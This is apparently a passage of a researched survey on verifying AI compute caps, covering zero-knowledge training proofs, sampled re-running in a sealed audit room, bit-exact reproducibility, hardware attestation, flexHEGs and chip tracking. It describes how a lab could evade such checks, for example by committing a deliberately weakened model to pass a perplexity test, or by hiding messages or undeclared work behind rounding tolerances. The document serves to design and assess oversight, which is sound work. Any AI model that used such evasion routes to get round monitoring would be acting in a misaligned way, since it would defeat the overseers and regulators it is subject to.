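The total cost is about 2% to 10% of the training budget. Most of that comes from making the results repeatable, which slowed the small model by 1.6% with short texts and 8.2% with longer ones. Nobody has run the whole system, even on a small model. The speed of the proofs is an assumption that may be optimistic, according to the paper, and the figure of 90 equations per multiplication could be from 50 to 150.

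The $326,000 would pay for 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 checks of single layers, 100 checks of six layers in a row, and ten proofs of a full step. Ten full proofs have only about a 10% chance of including a false step if 1% of the steps are false. Fully proving each of the 1,000 sampled steps in the calculation above, at $14,000 each, would cost $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. Proving only some layers in each step would cost less but could also miss errors in the unproved layers.

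The estimate for these full proofs assumes 2,048 tokens, whereas a typical step in Meta's run used 16 million. One H100, at 40% utilisation, could do the training computation for 2,048 tokens in about 13 seconds. The proof would take 1,024 chips about seven hours, or about two million times as much chip time. The paper claims an overhead roughly 100,000 times lower than the estimate of 500,000, but it achieves this by proving very little of the run, and the proofs themselves remain extremely slow.

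As with inference proofs, rival governments have the most reason to use such slow proofs. If both labs are under one government's authority, its auditor could use the same hashes and taps and rerun the sampled steps on ordinary chips instead of requiring a proof.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a proof of concept could be ready for deployment in about 36 months, or by mid-2029. They expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years. Their schedule depends on progress in several fields at once, and even if it holds, the design would come too late for a cap that starts in January 2027, as in Dean and Larsen's example.

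### The problems still to solve

The paper lists 13 open problems and describes proving backpropagation (the calculation in the backward pass) as the riskiest. Its overview says nobody has done this for a million weights or more. That appears to contradict the paper's own account of earlier work, which includes zkDL and VeriLoRA.

The overview is wrong as worded, but the detailed description of the problem identifies a real gap. Nobody has shown a proof of backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. zkDL, Kaizen and VeriLoRA all prove calculations in a finite field instead. The networks in zkDL and Kaizen are not large language models, and VeriLoRA leaves almost all of the model's weights unchanged. The authors say they would have to redesign the protocol if a proof in the chips' own arithmetic turns out to be impractical even for a million weights.

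Several other problems concern the chips and the network:

- *Attention.* The backward pass through a model's attention layers runs 23% to 82% slower when its results have to be exactly repeatable, and the penalty grows with the length of the text. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to get it below 5%.
- *Matching traffic to calculations.* A tap sees a stream of bytes, often partial sums on their way to being added together. Nvidia's communication software arranges these bytes differently depending on its settings, so the parties would need a fixed, documented format. They could modify the software, add a layer that makes a standard copy of each message, or persuade Nvidia to support such a format.
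- *Traffic inside a server.* Large training runs often split each matrix product among the eight chips in a server. These chips exchange results over internal links that the taps can't see. Nvidia's current security features neither offer the necessary access nor work fast enough to fill the gap.

The remaining problems come from the mixture-of-experts models that labs now train, in which a small network decides which experts process each token. The lab would also have to commit to these decisions and prove them, and the decisions change the pattern of traffic between servers. FlashProve works only for mixture-of-experts models, while this design works only for dense ones, so a lab couldn't yet use both for the same model.

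Reinforcement learning is harder still because the lab can't commit in advance to data that the model has yet to generate. The lab would have to commit to the random numbers used to generate each attempt and prove that the model produced it. If another model scores the attempts, the Verifier must also know how the lab trained that model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can determine whether an answer is correct.

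Labs also train models across several data centres, and different companies or countries may control the links between them. Taps at different sites would have to agree on the order of events despite delays and mismatched clocks, and some of the taps' owners might be dishonest.

Dense pre-training was a sensible place to start because it is the simplest case and later stages of training build on it. But if a lab's cap counted all forms of training, a proof system limited to dense pre-training would cover only part of the total. The lab would still need another way to account for reinforcement learning.

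### Proving the result instead of the run

Liang and colleagues, writing four months after Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, still say that a proof of full training requires a prohibitive amount of computation for large language models. Their system, zkLLMPoT, instead proves how well the finished model performs. The lab commits to the weights, the Verifier then chooses some text, and the lab proves how well the committed model predicts it. The amount of computation this proof requires does not depend on the number of training steps.

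Reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens. A model with 13 billion weights would take 131 seconds, and the Verifier needs less than half a second. These figures come from adding up separate tests of the main operations on artificial data, so a complete proof of a real model may take longer.

A proof of this kind would suit a limit based on perplexity, which OpenAI has suggested as an alternative to a FLOP cap, because the proved score converts directly into perplexity. The Verifier could choose fresh text each time, so the lab could not prepare for the test. The proof can't show whether a lab stayed below a FLOP cap.

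But Liang and colleagues designed the system to catch a lab that exaggerates how good its model is. Under a perplexity limit, a lab would instead want its model to look worse. It could commit to a deliberately weakened copy, pass the test with that copy, and use the better model. The Verifier would therefore also need evidence, such as proofs of sampled replies, that the tested weights are the ones the lab actually runs, including for its own research.

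## Re-running a sample of the work

A Verifier can check a training step or a reply to a customer without a proof by having someone repeat the work and compare the result with the record. Shavit's proposal depended on this, and so does the low-trust system Cankaya drafted for rival states. Repeating the work takes about as much computation as doing it the first time, and far less than a proof. But the machine that repeats it has to hold the lab's weights and data, so the two sides must agree on who owns and guards it.

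### The audit room

Cankaya would put three small clusters, rather than one shared machine, in a sealed room inside the Prover's data centre. One would be trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. The clusters would use hardware and software from different suppliers. The room might need only three racks.

Suppose the taps recorded a hash in March, and the lab's manifest lists it as a model's answer to a customer. In May the Verifier decides to check it:

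1. The Verifier sends the hash into the room through a one-way fibre.
2. The Prover supplies the original traffic, the manifest entry and the settings needed to repeat the work. Optical splitters give all three clusters the same input.
3. Each cluster hashes the traffic and compares the result with the hash from March.
4. Each cluster runs the declared model again and compares its output with the recorded answer.
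5. Each cluster applies the agreed rule, such as whether the model is on an approved list.
6. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves on a fibre that both sides can read.

If the record passes, the message contains only the hash that the Verifier sent. *If you can't trust then verify*, an online essay, describes a similar design with thousands of these challenges a day.

If the Prover's cluster falsely reported a match, the Verifier's cluster would report a different result, so no verdict would leave the room and the parties would investigate. If the Verifier's cluster added part of the model's weights to its verdict, its output would differ from the other two and would not leave the room either. The third cluster could help investigators work out which machine was at fault. But this protection fails if all three clusters share a flaw, so Cankaya wants them to have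 as little code in common as possible.

A government may fully trust only a simple device that it built itself, and such a device would be too slow to run a large model. Cankaya would therefore pair it with ordinary AI chips. The device would give the chips the inputs but not the recorded answer, then compare their output with that answer. A compromised chip could not fake a match because it would not have the answer to copy.

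Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. A system called CIVET used simple hardware that both sides could inspect to analyse radiation readings from warheads, and showed inspectors only a go or no-go result. Researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Re-running AI work requires complex chips, so in Cankaya's design each side brings its own.

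Other proposals put the machine that re-runs the work elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests a separate data centre that both sides verify, and considers this possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. A single shared site would be easier to guard than a room in every data centre, but the lab would have to send its secrets there. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a customer repeats the work inside a trusted execution environment, and relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of guards. If one government has authority over both labs, its auditor can own the machine.

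### What each side could still learn

The Prover learns which records the Verifier wants to check. If the Verifier chooses them at random, this says nothing about what it suspects.

The Verifier could learn much more, because its cluster works directly on the lab's weights and the text of the lab's customers. Cankaya would tolerate hidden signals of up to a few kilobits per second from the lab's own servers, but he thinks that even fewer than ten bits from the audit room could matter. Three bits, for example, could tell a rival which of eight training methods the lab uses. He would therefore guard the room much more strictly than the rest of the building. The Prover might also insist that inspectors come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

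Walls can't stop information from leaking through deliberate faults. The Verifier could build its cluster to give a wrong verdict whenever the lab's model has a certain feature. The clusters would then disagree and no verdict would leave the room, so the Verifier would learn that the model has the feature. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault, but a cluster that could choose which of 1,000 challenges to spoil would reveal about ten bits with a single fault. He wants the parties to agree in advance how many faults to accept before treating them as suspicious.

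### Why the same work can give different results

Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Take a machine that keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first order, rounding removes each small number in turn. In the second, the small numbers together are large enough to survive.

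*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example of how the order of addition can change a computer's result. It adds 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2, then adds them again with the last two numbers swapped. The two 32-bit totals differ only in the final bit, but rounding them to 16 bits gives 23.390625 for the first order and 23.375 for the second.

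A GPU splits each long sum among many parallel units and then combines their partial totals. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). Batch size changes with customer demand, so the same question can produce slightly different numbers at different times of day.

If an auditor accepts near matches to allow for rounding differences, a lab could hide messages in its model's word choices, change its software without saying so, or add undeclared requests to a batch, then blame any mismatch on rounding. Such an allowance has already undermined proof-of-learning, a method published in 2021 that compared a lab's saved weights with a re-run and accepted small differences. Srivastava and colleagues cite several papers showing that a cheat could forge these records. *Trusting What You Cannot See* still accepts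 results within a tolerance, which may be enough for a customer checking on a supplier but is a weak basis for a treaty.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that very little of this variation is truly random. He ran unmodified versions of two common inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on rented Nvidia chips, typically with texts of about 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs under the same conditions almost always matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. Adding other requests to a batch often changed an answer's numbers, but the content of those requests never affected them.

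Cankaya found only one real source of randomness, atomic addition, in which parallel units add to a running total in whatever order they finish. Inference programs now rarely use it, although some code for unpacking weights stored as small integers still does. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* also named the choice of experts in mixture-of-experts models as a source of mismatches. Cankaya tested several such models, and all but one gave identical results each time. He traced the exception to the unpacking of its integer weights.

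To repeat a calculation exactly, an auditor therefore needs a record of:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format the lab used
- how the lab divided the model among its chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each forward pass

Only the batch size changes while the model is running, so the lab has to log just one extra number per pass.

The auditor doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. He tested it against four types of chip, using a small language model called Qwen3-4B. For the model's feed-forward layers, it matched every number from all four types. For an attention layer processing a 4,000-token text, it matched all 71 million numbers he compared.

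Once the lab has declared its conditions, it can no longer excuse a mismatch, which can reveal a larger batch or different software. But the results don't always reveal batch size. In Cankaya's own tests, some changes in batch size left the numbers unchanged, and batch size made no difference when the chips processed prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. In those cases, a lab could add undeclared requests without altering the numbers.

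Cankaya's program is a slow prototype, but sampling keeps the work small. Suppose an auditor checks a sample of 3,200 requests a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. This takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP a day and gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% of records are false. Cankaya estimates that an auditor would need tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, depending on text length and sample size.

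Cankaya's experiments covered only inference on Nvidia chips, and the imitation program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models. Training is harder to re-run exactly because some common software for the backward pass uses atomic addition, which is not deterministic. Deterministic replacements exist, and Cankaya says developers of the largest models already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce.

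### What repeatable results cost

Some labs avoid the problem of batch size by using software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests arrive. According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines, an American AI company, lost about 20% of its throughput with this method in 2025, while the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported minimal overhead for its V4 model in April 2026. An auditor who checks such a lab doesn't need to know the batch size, but can't tell from the answers whether the lab used an undeclared one.

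Srivastava and colleagues make training produce the same results on different types of chip. The lab calculates with extra digits and rounds after every layer. When a value is close to a rounding boundary, the lab records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice. For GPT-2, the auditor needed only about 20 of these corrections per training step. However, the lab could not tell in advance which ones the auditor would need, so it had to store about 20 MB of records per step.

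| Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Logging the conditions of inference (Cankaya) | One extra number per forward pass |
| Inference that does not depend on batch size | About 20% of throughput at Thinking Machines, minimal at DeepSeek |
| Repeatable training of a model with 7 billion weights (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 1.6–8.2% more time |
| Training that matches across types of chip (Srivastava and colleagues) | 20–40% more time for the lab, 30–70% for the auditor |

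The figures for training come from small models. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for a cluster of many thousands of chips.

### Finding the first false step

Srivastava and colleagues consider a commercial dispute in which a customer pays a company to train a model, suspects it of cheating, and asks an auditor to repeat the training. The company and the auditor each hash the weights at regular checkpoints and build a Merkle tree from the hashes. If the roots match, the company did what it promised. If they differ, the company and the auditor search for the first step on which they disagree.

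Suppose a run has a million steps, with a hash after each, and the company swapped in different weights at step 700,001. The company and the auditor first compare their hashes for step 500,000. These match, so the disagreement begins later. Their hashes for step 750,000 differ, so it begins somewhere between the two. Each comparison halves the range, and 2^20 is slightly more than a million, so about 20 comparisons are enough to find that the two sides agree after step 700,000 and disagree after step 700,001. A judge then has to repeat only that one step to see who is right. The search also protects an honest company, since an auditor can't just assert that the training was wrong.

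This method is called optimistic because nobody does the extra work unless there is a dispute. It worked for GPT-2 and for an image-recognition network with 23 million weights. Training and auditing the network VGG-11 took 6 seconds per step, while Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove one step.

But the auditor must repeat the whole run before the search can begin. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would mean another 68 days on 16,384 chips. Two designs have the auditor repeat only a random sample of the run. In *OVIG* (2026), the company commits to its saved states after training, and a committee repeats some of the intervals between them. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), the company seals its records before the auditor chooses any steps. If the company saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and the auditor picks step 700,600, the auditor starts from the checkpoint at 700,000 and repeats 600 steps, comparing the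 results at each step.

With that spacing, an average check repeats about 500 steps, or 0.05% of a million-step run, so 100 checks would use about 5% of the original training compute. As with sampled proofs, these checks would probably miss a single false step. They would have only about a 5% chance of catching a company that swapped the weights just once. An auditor who wants certainty can repeat the whole run. That is expensive, but no proof system can yet offer the same certainty for a run of this size at any plausible price.

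Both designs assume that a customer has hired someone else to do the training. The task in OVIG is public, and the tested version of ReplayAudit doesn't check that the training examples came from the agreed dataset. A rival's data would have to stay in the audit room, and three racks might not be enough to run the checks. One step of the Llama 3.1 run would take one H100 about 27 hours at 40% utilisation. An average check of 500 steps would take 128 H100s more than four days, and each of the three clusters would have to do the same work. The lab could shorten the checks by saving checkpoints more often, but that would take more storage, and saving one every 1,000 steps already takes 810 terabytes for the weights alone.

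### Re-running or proving

| | Re-running | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to check a reply | About the same as the original, for each cluster | 70–95 times the original, with FlashProve |
| Computation to check a full training step | About the same as the original, for each cluster | About two million times the original, by estimate |
| Who handles the lab's secrets | Machines in the audit room, including the Verifier's | Only the lab |
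| What the Verifier must trust | Its own cluster and the guards | The proof system and its software |
| Readiness | Tested in parts, but nobody has built the full room | Working prototype for replies, design only for large training runs |

Exact re-running and the proposed training proofs both need repeatable arithmetic, so work on deterministic training helps whichever method the parties choose.

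The compute needed to prove customer replies is no longer a good reason to prefer re-running them. An H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each to a model like Llama 4 Maverick in about half an hour. At FlashProve's speed, proving the same number of tokens would take about two days. Either job would use a tiny share of the compute at a lab with thousands of chips. For training, the difference is so large that a lab could prove only fragments of the steps an auditor could repeat in full.

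Re-running is Cankaya's first choice because he wants a system that can be in place within months and uses hardware already on sale. The audit room can also run any program the parties agree on, including AI inspectors that judge what a piece of work was for. He would replace the room with proofs if they become good enough, because the Verifier's machines would then never handle the lab's secrets. He leaves open how much more computation a proof would need if it had to reproduce a chip's rounding. FlashProve avoids this problem by proving an integer version of the model.

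Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are more optimistic about proofs. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months because their design uses existing chips and proves only a sample of the work. The slower option they compare it with is custom verification chips, not an audit room. Their method also has the lab re-run some of the work.

Cankaya's timetable looks optimistic too. The documentation for *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, reports Amodo Design's grades for the 17 engineering projects needed for taps and re-running. Only four were active, and most of the others had not started or were not on track. But re-running needs no breakthrough in cryptography, and an auditor with legal powers could begin with ordinary machines under its own control. Rival governments that want to check training before mid-2029 would probably have to build the room.

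## Attestation by trusted hardware

Re-running and proofs both check the lab's records after the work is done. With attestation, the training machines would themselves sign a statement of how much training they had done. Nobody has to repeat the work, and a rival sees only the signed total. But the Verifier has to trust chips that another company designed and that the Prover keeps in its own building.

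### From the factory to the signed report

Attestation starts in the factory, where the manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.

When the server starts up, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it and folds the result into a running value:

M₁ = H(firmware)

M₂ = H(M₁, operating system)

M₃ = H(M₂, program)

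Software that loads later can extend this chain but can't rewrite it. If the lab changes one line of the firmware, M₁ changes, and so do M₂ and M₃.

When the Verifier sends its random number, the chip signs a report containing that number along with M₃ and settings such as whether memory encryption is on. The Verifier checks the signature, the number and the manufacturer's certificate, and compares M₃ with the value it calculated from its own copies of the approved software.

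*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this method to AI reviews of grant proposals. It cautions that the strength of the evidence depends on the chip's protections, an up-to-date list of approved hashes, and the manufacturer's attestation service.

An AI server needs two attestation reports. In a typical current server, an Intel processor signs one covering the software it runs and an Nvidia GPU signs the other, so the Verifier has to trust both companies. The lab can encrypt its weights and have a key server release the key only after both reports pass.

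An attestation report describes a machine at only one moment, so the network described in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) repeats the checks while its machines are running. Its key server also ties each protected system to the network address from which it first passed the checks, which makes it harder for an owner to copy the disk and start it elsewhere.

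### Counting FLOP inside the protected area

These reports identify the running program but not how much computation it has done, so the Verifier can check a compute cap only if the program counts its own computation. The Verifier must also know the program to calculate its expected hash, but the lab wants to keep its training code secret.

The way around this is to split the software in two. A public program, the counter, goes into the measured chain. The lab's private training code runs under the counter's control, and the Verifier never sees it. Whenever the training code multiplies two matrices, the counter adds the FLOP to a running total. For 2,048 tokens and a layer with 16,384 by 16,384 weights, it would add

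2 × 2,048 × 16,384 × 16,384 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP.

The counter signs each checkpoint together with the running total, so the lab can't resume training with a lower total. When training ends, it signs a statement that training the weights with a certain hash took less than 10^25 FLOP. The chip's report can include the counter's public key, which shows that the statement came from the approved program.

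The hard part is recognising matrix multiplications, because labs write their own low-level GPU code and don't have to label what it does. The counter would have to work out what the code does even if the lab had disguised it, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. It probably couldn't rely on the GPU's own performance measurements, because Nvidia disables its tracing tools in confidential mode to prevent leaks.

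A cruder counter could avoid the problem by assuming the chips run at top speed every second. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would give the same upper bound as a calculation from the chips and dates alone, about two and a half times the true figure. A lab might accept that overestimate if the cap were generous.

### What chips on sale in 2026 can do

According to the account of the May AViD workshop, the confidential computing features of current chips are typically unsuitable for large-scale training, or for running frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes. Soon afterwards, Amean Asad, one of the speakers, published measurements with Grunseid that show how much the newest chips have improved. For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), they ran each job on the same server, which had eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, with the protections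 on and off.

| Work | Loss of speed with the protections on |
|---|---|
| Serving a large model on four or eight GPUs, well configured | 1.5–3% |
| Serving a small model on one GPU with unmodified software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The GPUs do arithmetic about as fast as before. The delays come from encrypting the data and commands that pass between GPUs or between a GPU and the main processor. Better software removed almost all of the slowdown on a single GPU, but the slowdown in training comes from encrypted traffic between GPUs, which software can't avoid. If the training slowdown stayed at 10–13% on a large cluster, the 68-day run of Llama 3.1 405B would have taken seven to nine days longer.

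The tests covered only one server, so they don't show whether it would stay that low across many. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, which is too little even to train Llama 3.1 405B. The running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps for that model would take 3.2 terabytes at 32 bits each. A frontier training run has to be spread across thousands of servers, which confidential mode makes much harder.

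Normally a GPU passes its data straight to the network card. Confidential mode blocks that route, so the data must go through the main processor at both ends. The encrypted link between a GPU and the main processor carries about 10 gigabytes per second, while servers of this class often have 50 gigabytes per second of network bandwidth per GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect on training. They expect a new standard, TDISP, to restore the direct route by bringing the network card into the protected area, but the necessary hardware and drivers are not yet available on the system they tested.

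The same link may become a bigger problem as GPUs get faster. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that one common program for serving models lost about 10% of its speed on an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 but about 26% on the much faster B300. The faster GPU finishes its work sooner but waits just as long for data.

So a lab could already use attestation to show which model it is serving, with little overhead. The workshop's assessment still seems right for frontier training. Asad and Grunseid also assumed the chips were secure and measured only the overhead of that security.

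### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Nvidia and Intel built their protections mainly for customers who rent machines and don't want the owner to see their data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the flexHEG, hardware designed for verification from the start. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a simpler chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could read them, encrypt them and sign statements about them. Anyone could inspect the guarantee processor's design.

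The guarantee processors count compute by attaching a signed receipt to every intermediate result. Suppose chips A, B and C contribute 4 × 10^24, 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a set of weights. Their processors combine the receipts into one for 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then reduce that to the statement "less than 10^25 FLOP", and only this statement goes to the Verifier.

Adding up receipts can count the same work twice. If chip A does 4 × 10^24 FLOP and sends the result to B and C, and each of them adds 1 × 10^24, then B and C each hold a receipt for 5 × 10^24. The two receipts sum to 10 × 10^24, but the three chips did only 6 × 10^24, so receipts have to record where each contribution came from.

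This record would close a gap in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' zero-knowledge design, where a lab could start the count from weights it had already trained in secret. FlexHEG receipts go back to the random numbers from which training started, so secretly trained weights would have no valid history. A lab might still disguise outside compute as training data, such as text written by a larger model. Petrie and colleagues think this problem is probably solvable.

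The processors could support other claims about training too:

- *Data.* Receipts could include hashes of the training data, which the lab could later show to an auditor.
- *Methods.* Receipts might show whether the lab used reinforcement learning.
- *Absence of a large run.* If receipts for permitted work and idle time add up to the chips' full capacity, the chips had no time left for a forbidden run.

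FlexHEGs could also enforce a cap by blocking any operation that would take a model over it. The owner, a government or a group of states could hold the power to change the rules. To keep the rules current, the processor could stop the AI chip if no update arrived for about three months.

Enforcement requires a stronger enclosure than verification does. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an enclosure used for verification needs only to show signs of tampering, so that nobody could open many of them unnoticed. One used for enforcement must also disable the chip before an attacker can get around the rules or extract the chip's keys.

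Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares flexHEGs with two other ways to meter compute on a chip. The first uses thousands of tiny circuits across the chip that each deduct from an allowance the owner must renew. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The second adapts the performance counters already in H100s. This would be the cheapest option but also the easiest to defeat, because the counters were meant for debugging and the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari classes on-chip metering as needing more research, a category for ideas without working prototypes, and notes that no published work addresses how much a guarantee processor would slow the AI chip.

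### The case against chips that both sides must trust

A signed report is only as trustworthy as the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and the people who guard the keys. If one of them secretly helps the Prover, a false report can look exactly like a true one. The Prover also holds the chips for years, and researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on commercial trusted execution environments.

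Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial supplier to resist pressure from a foreign government, let alone its own. He recommends that researchers give very low priority to building AI chips or general-purpose processors that two such states could both trust. Building one would require proving that it contains no hidden flaw. He cites an experiment in which researchers altered a chip during manufacture without adding a component or changing its layout, a change that even an electron microscope would have had great difficulty finding. His own system avoids the problem by having each side's devices check the other's.

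Cankaya has a competing design to promote, but specialists in chip manufacturing share part of his concern. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique gives enough protection against sabotage. Unlike Cankaya, they argue for using several overlapping techniques.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that existing commercial chips would probably not be secure enough for a treaty, partly because manufacturers rush them to market. They suggest that the states design the security parts together and justify every choice to each other. They think this would make it much harder to plant subtle weaknesses, as the US National Security Agency is suspected of having done in two American encryption standards.

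A factory could depart from an open design, so Aarne and Petrie would put inspectors from each side in the factories, have independent laboratories test the chips, and take apart about one finished device in 1,000 for detailed imaging. If a factory had altered 1,000 devices, this sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time.

The sample helps detect secret training because secret training takes many chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 800 H100s for a year, at 40% utilisation, and the sample would have a 55% chance of including at least one of them. To finish in three months, the Prover would need about 3,200 altered chips, and the chance would rise to 96%. But these figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines, which Cankaya doubts. Baker and colleagues also list comparing a scanned chip with its design as an unsolved problem. The sample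 offers little protection against theft of a model, because a single compromised chip might be enough to steal one.

Another option is to use two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and to lock the device whenever their outputs differ. A flaw in one processor would not be enough to produce a false report. Aarne and Petrie suggest the duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. However, either bloc could shut down the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. A state that depends on those chips may find this risk harder to accept than some cheating. Both blocs would also have to trust the enclosure around the processors, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

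Guards and inspectors can make up for some of the hardware's weaknesses. Petrie and colleagues expect early flexHEGs to need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of who owns each device and where it is. This is sensible, but it makes attestation less attractive, since attestation was supposed to let chips report remotely.

Baker and colleagues treat on-chip security as one of six layers of verification, alongside network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of the six, but insecure ones may need replacing, and untrusted suppliers are a severe problem. A Prover that corrupted the chips would still have to avoid detection by the network taps and keep its staff from reporting it.

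### How long trustworthy chips would take

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years, but they advocate zero-knowledge proofs and so have a reason to stress how slow the alternative is.

But supporters of secure chips have given similar figures. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and others that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the chips into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Most of that time may be spent replacing chips that labs already own, and faster engineering wouldn't speed up the replacement.

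Retrofitting could save some of that time. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of a flexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Their estimate assumed a serious effort, and Ansari's survey in April 2026 found the technology still at the research stage.

A few companies now make almost all advanced AI chips, so a new security feature would have to go into only a few product lines. Ansari also warns that if more countries learn to make such chips before the feature is ready, some may leave it out.

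### One government or rival states

Two American labs that train on Nvidia chips are in the best position to use attestation. Neither has much reason to think that Nvidia would help the other cheat, and their government could punish anyone who did. An auditor could visit the data centres, check the enclosures and take sample chips away for testing. The main risk would be that one lab understates its total, and even the performance counters in existing chips might be enough to catch that while the labs cooperate. A lab that also trains on Google's or Amazon's chips would need equivalent reports from those companies.

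Even trusted hardware isn't ready to verify a cap on frontier training. It could first help with narrower rules, such as one that allows labs to serve only approved models, because these require attestation only of inference. Verifying full training would also require protected connections between servers and a compute counter that a lab can't manipulate. Until those exist, an auditor with legal access to the lab's logs could verify the cap with less new equipment.

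The same reports would be much less convincing between the United States and China. China would have to trust that an American company had not built in a weakness for the US government, and the United States would have to trust that Chinese engineers with physical access to the chips had not extracted any keys. If each country used its own chips instead, each would have to trust a manufacturer under the other's control.

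A jointly designed flexHEG might eventually overcome this, but not in time for an agreement in the next few years. Signed reports from ordinary chips could still serve as a second record to compare with the taps. If the chips reported a billion customer requests and the taps had captured traffic for only half of them, inspectors would know to look for the missing traffic.

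## Ruling out hidden machines and hidden work

A lab could prove every step of a declared training run and still break a compute cap by secretly doing a second run. The proof would be valid, but it would cover only the work the lab declared. The run that trained Llama 3.1 405B, for example, left more than four-fifths of its 16,384-chip cluster's annual capacity free. A lab might also own a cluster that nobody else knows about.

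Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The Verifier has to confirm that the lab did its declared work as described, and that the work followed the rules. It also has to account for all the time on the known data centres, and establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of AI chips. It makes sense to start with the hidden machines, because a Verifier can't put a tap on a cluster it hasn't found.

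### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. A secret site may be hard to spot, and several small sites can train one model together. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, which makes it easier to watch.

The count works like a stocktake. Suppose manufacturers have sold ten million H100s. Inspectors find 9.6 million at registered sites and confirm that owners scrapped another 250,000. The remaining 150,000, or 1.5%, are unaccounted for.

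Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, would set up a count like this for the United States and China. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the plan's rules. Chip factories, companies that buy the chips and data centres that house them would have to register and submit to inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would publish basic information, such as the size of each run, and the code they run would have to be verifiable. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely.

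The plan aims to track 98.5% of chips, according to a short summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). That would leave 1.5% untracked, as in the example above. At 40% utilisation, 150,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days, so tracking 98.5% of chips could not by itself enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

The 1.5% is easier to tolerate while declared projects are growing. The plan allows rapid growth in the early 2030s, when a secret project with so few of the world's chips would probably fall behind. It then calls for a pause in the mid-2030s, when the same project could catch up. The chip count would therefore have to be most accurate during the pause, when more chips than ever would be in circulation.

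Ordinary phones and computers are a smaller worry for now. The Astral Codex Ten essay reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. A government could hardly link that many without anyone noticing. The largest decentralised training run reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips in different places. But if production of consumer devices doubled, as it would by the mid-2030s at current growth rates, Plan A would limit their number or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. The plan assumes that large amounts of compute will remain possible to track for about ten years.

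Some critics called the plan a global surveillance state. The essay answers that governments already regulate medicines such as Xanax in much the same way, with inspections and registered factories and pharmacies. The comparison is fair for the burden on companies but less helpful on cheating, since drug inspectors don't have to catch a foreign government that is helping the factory.

### Keeping track of chips after the sale

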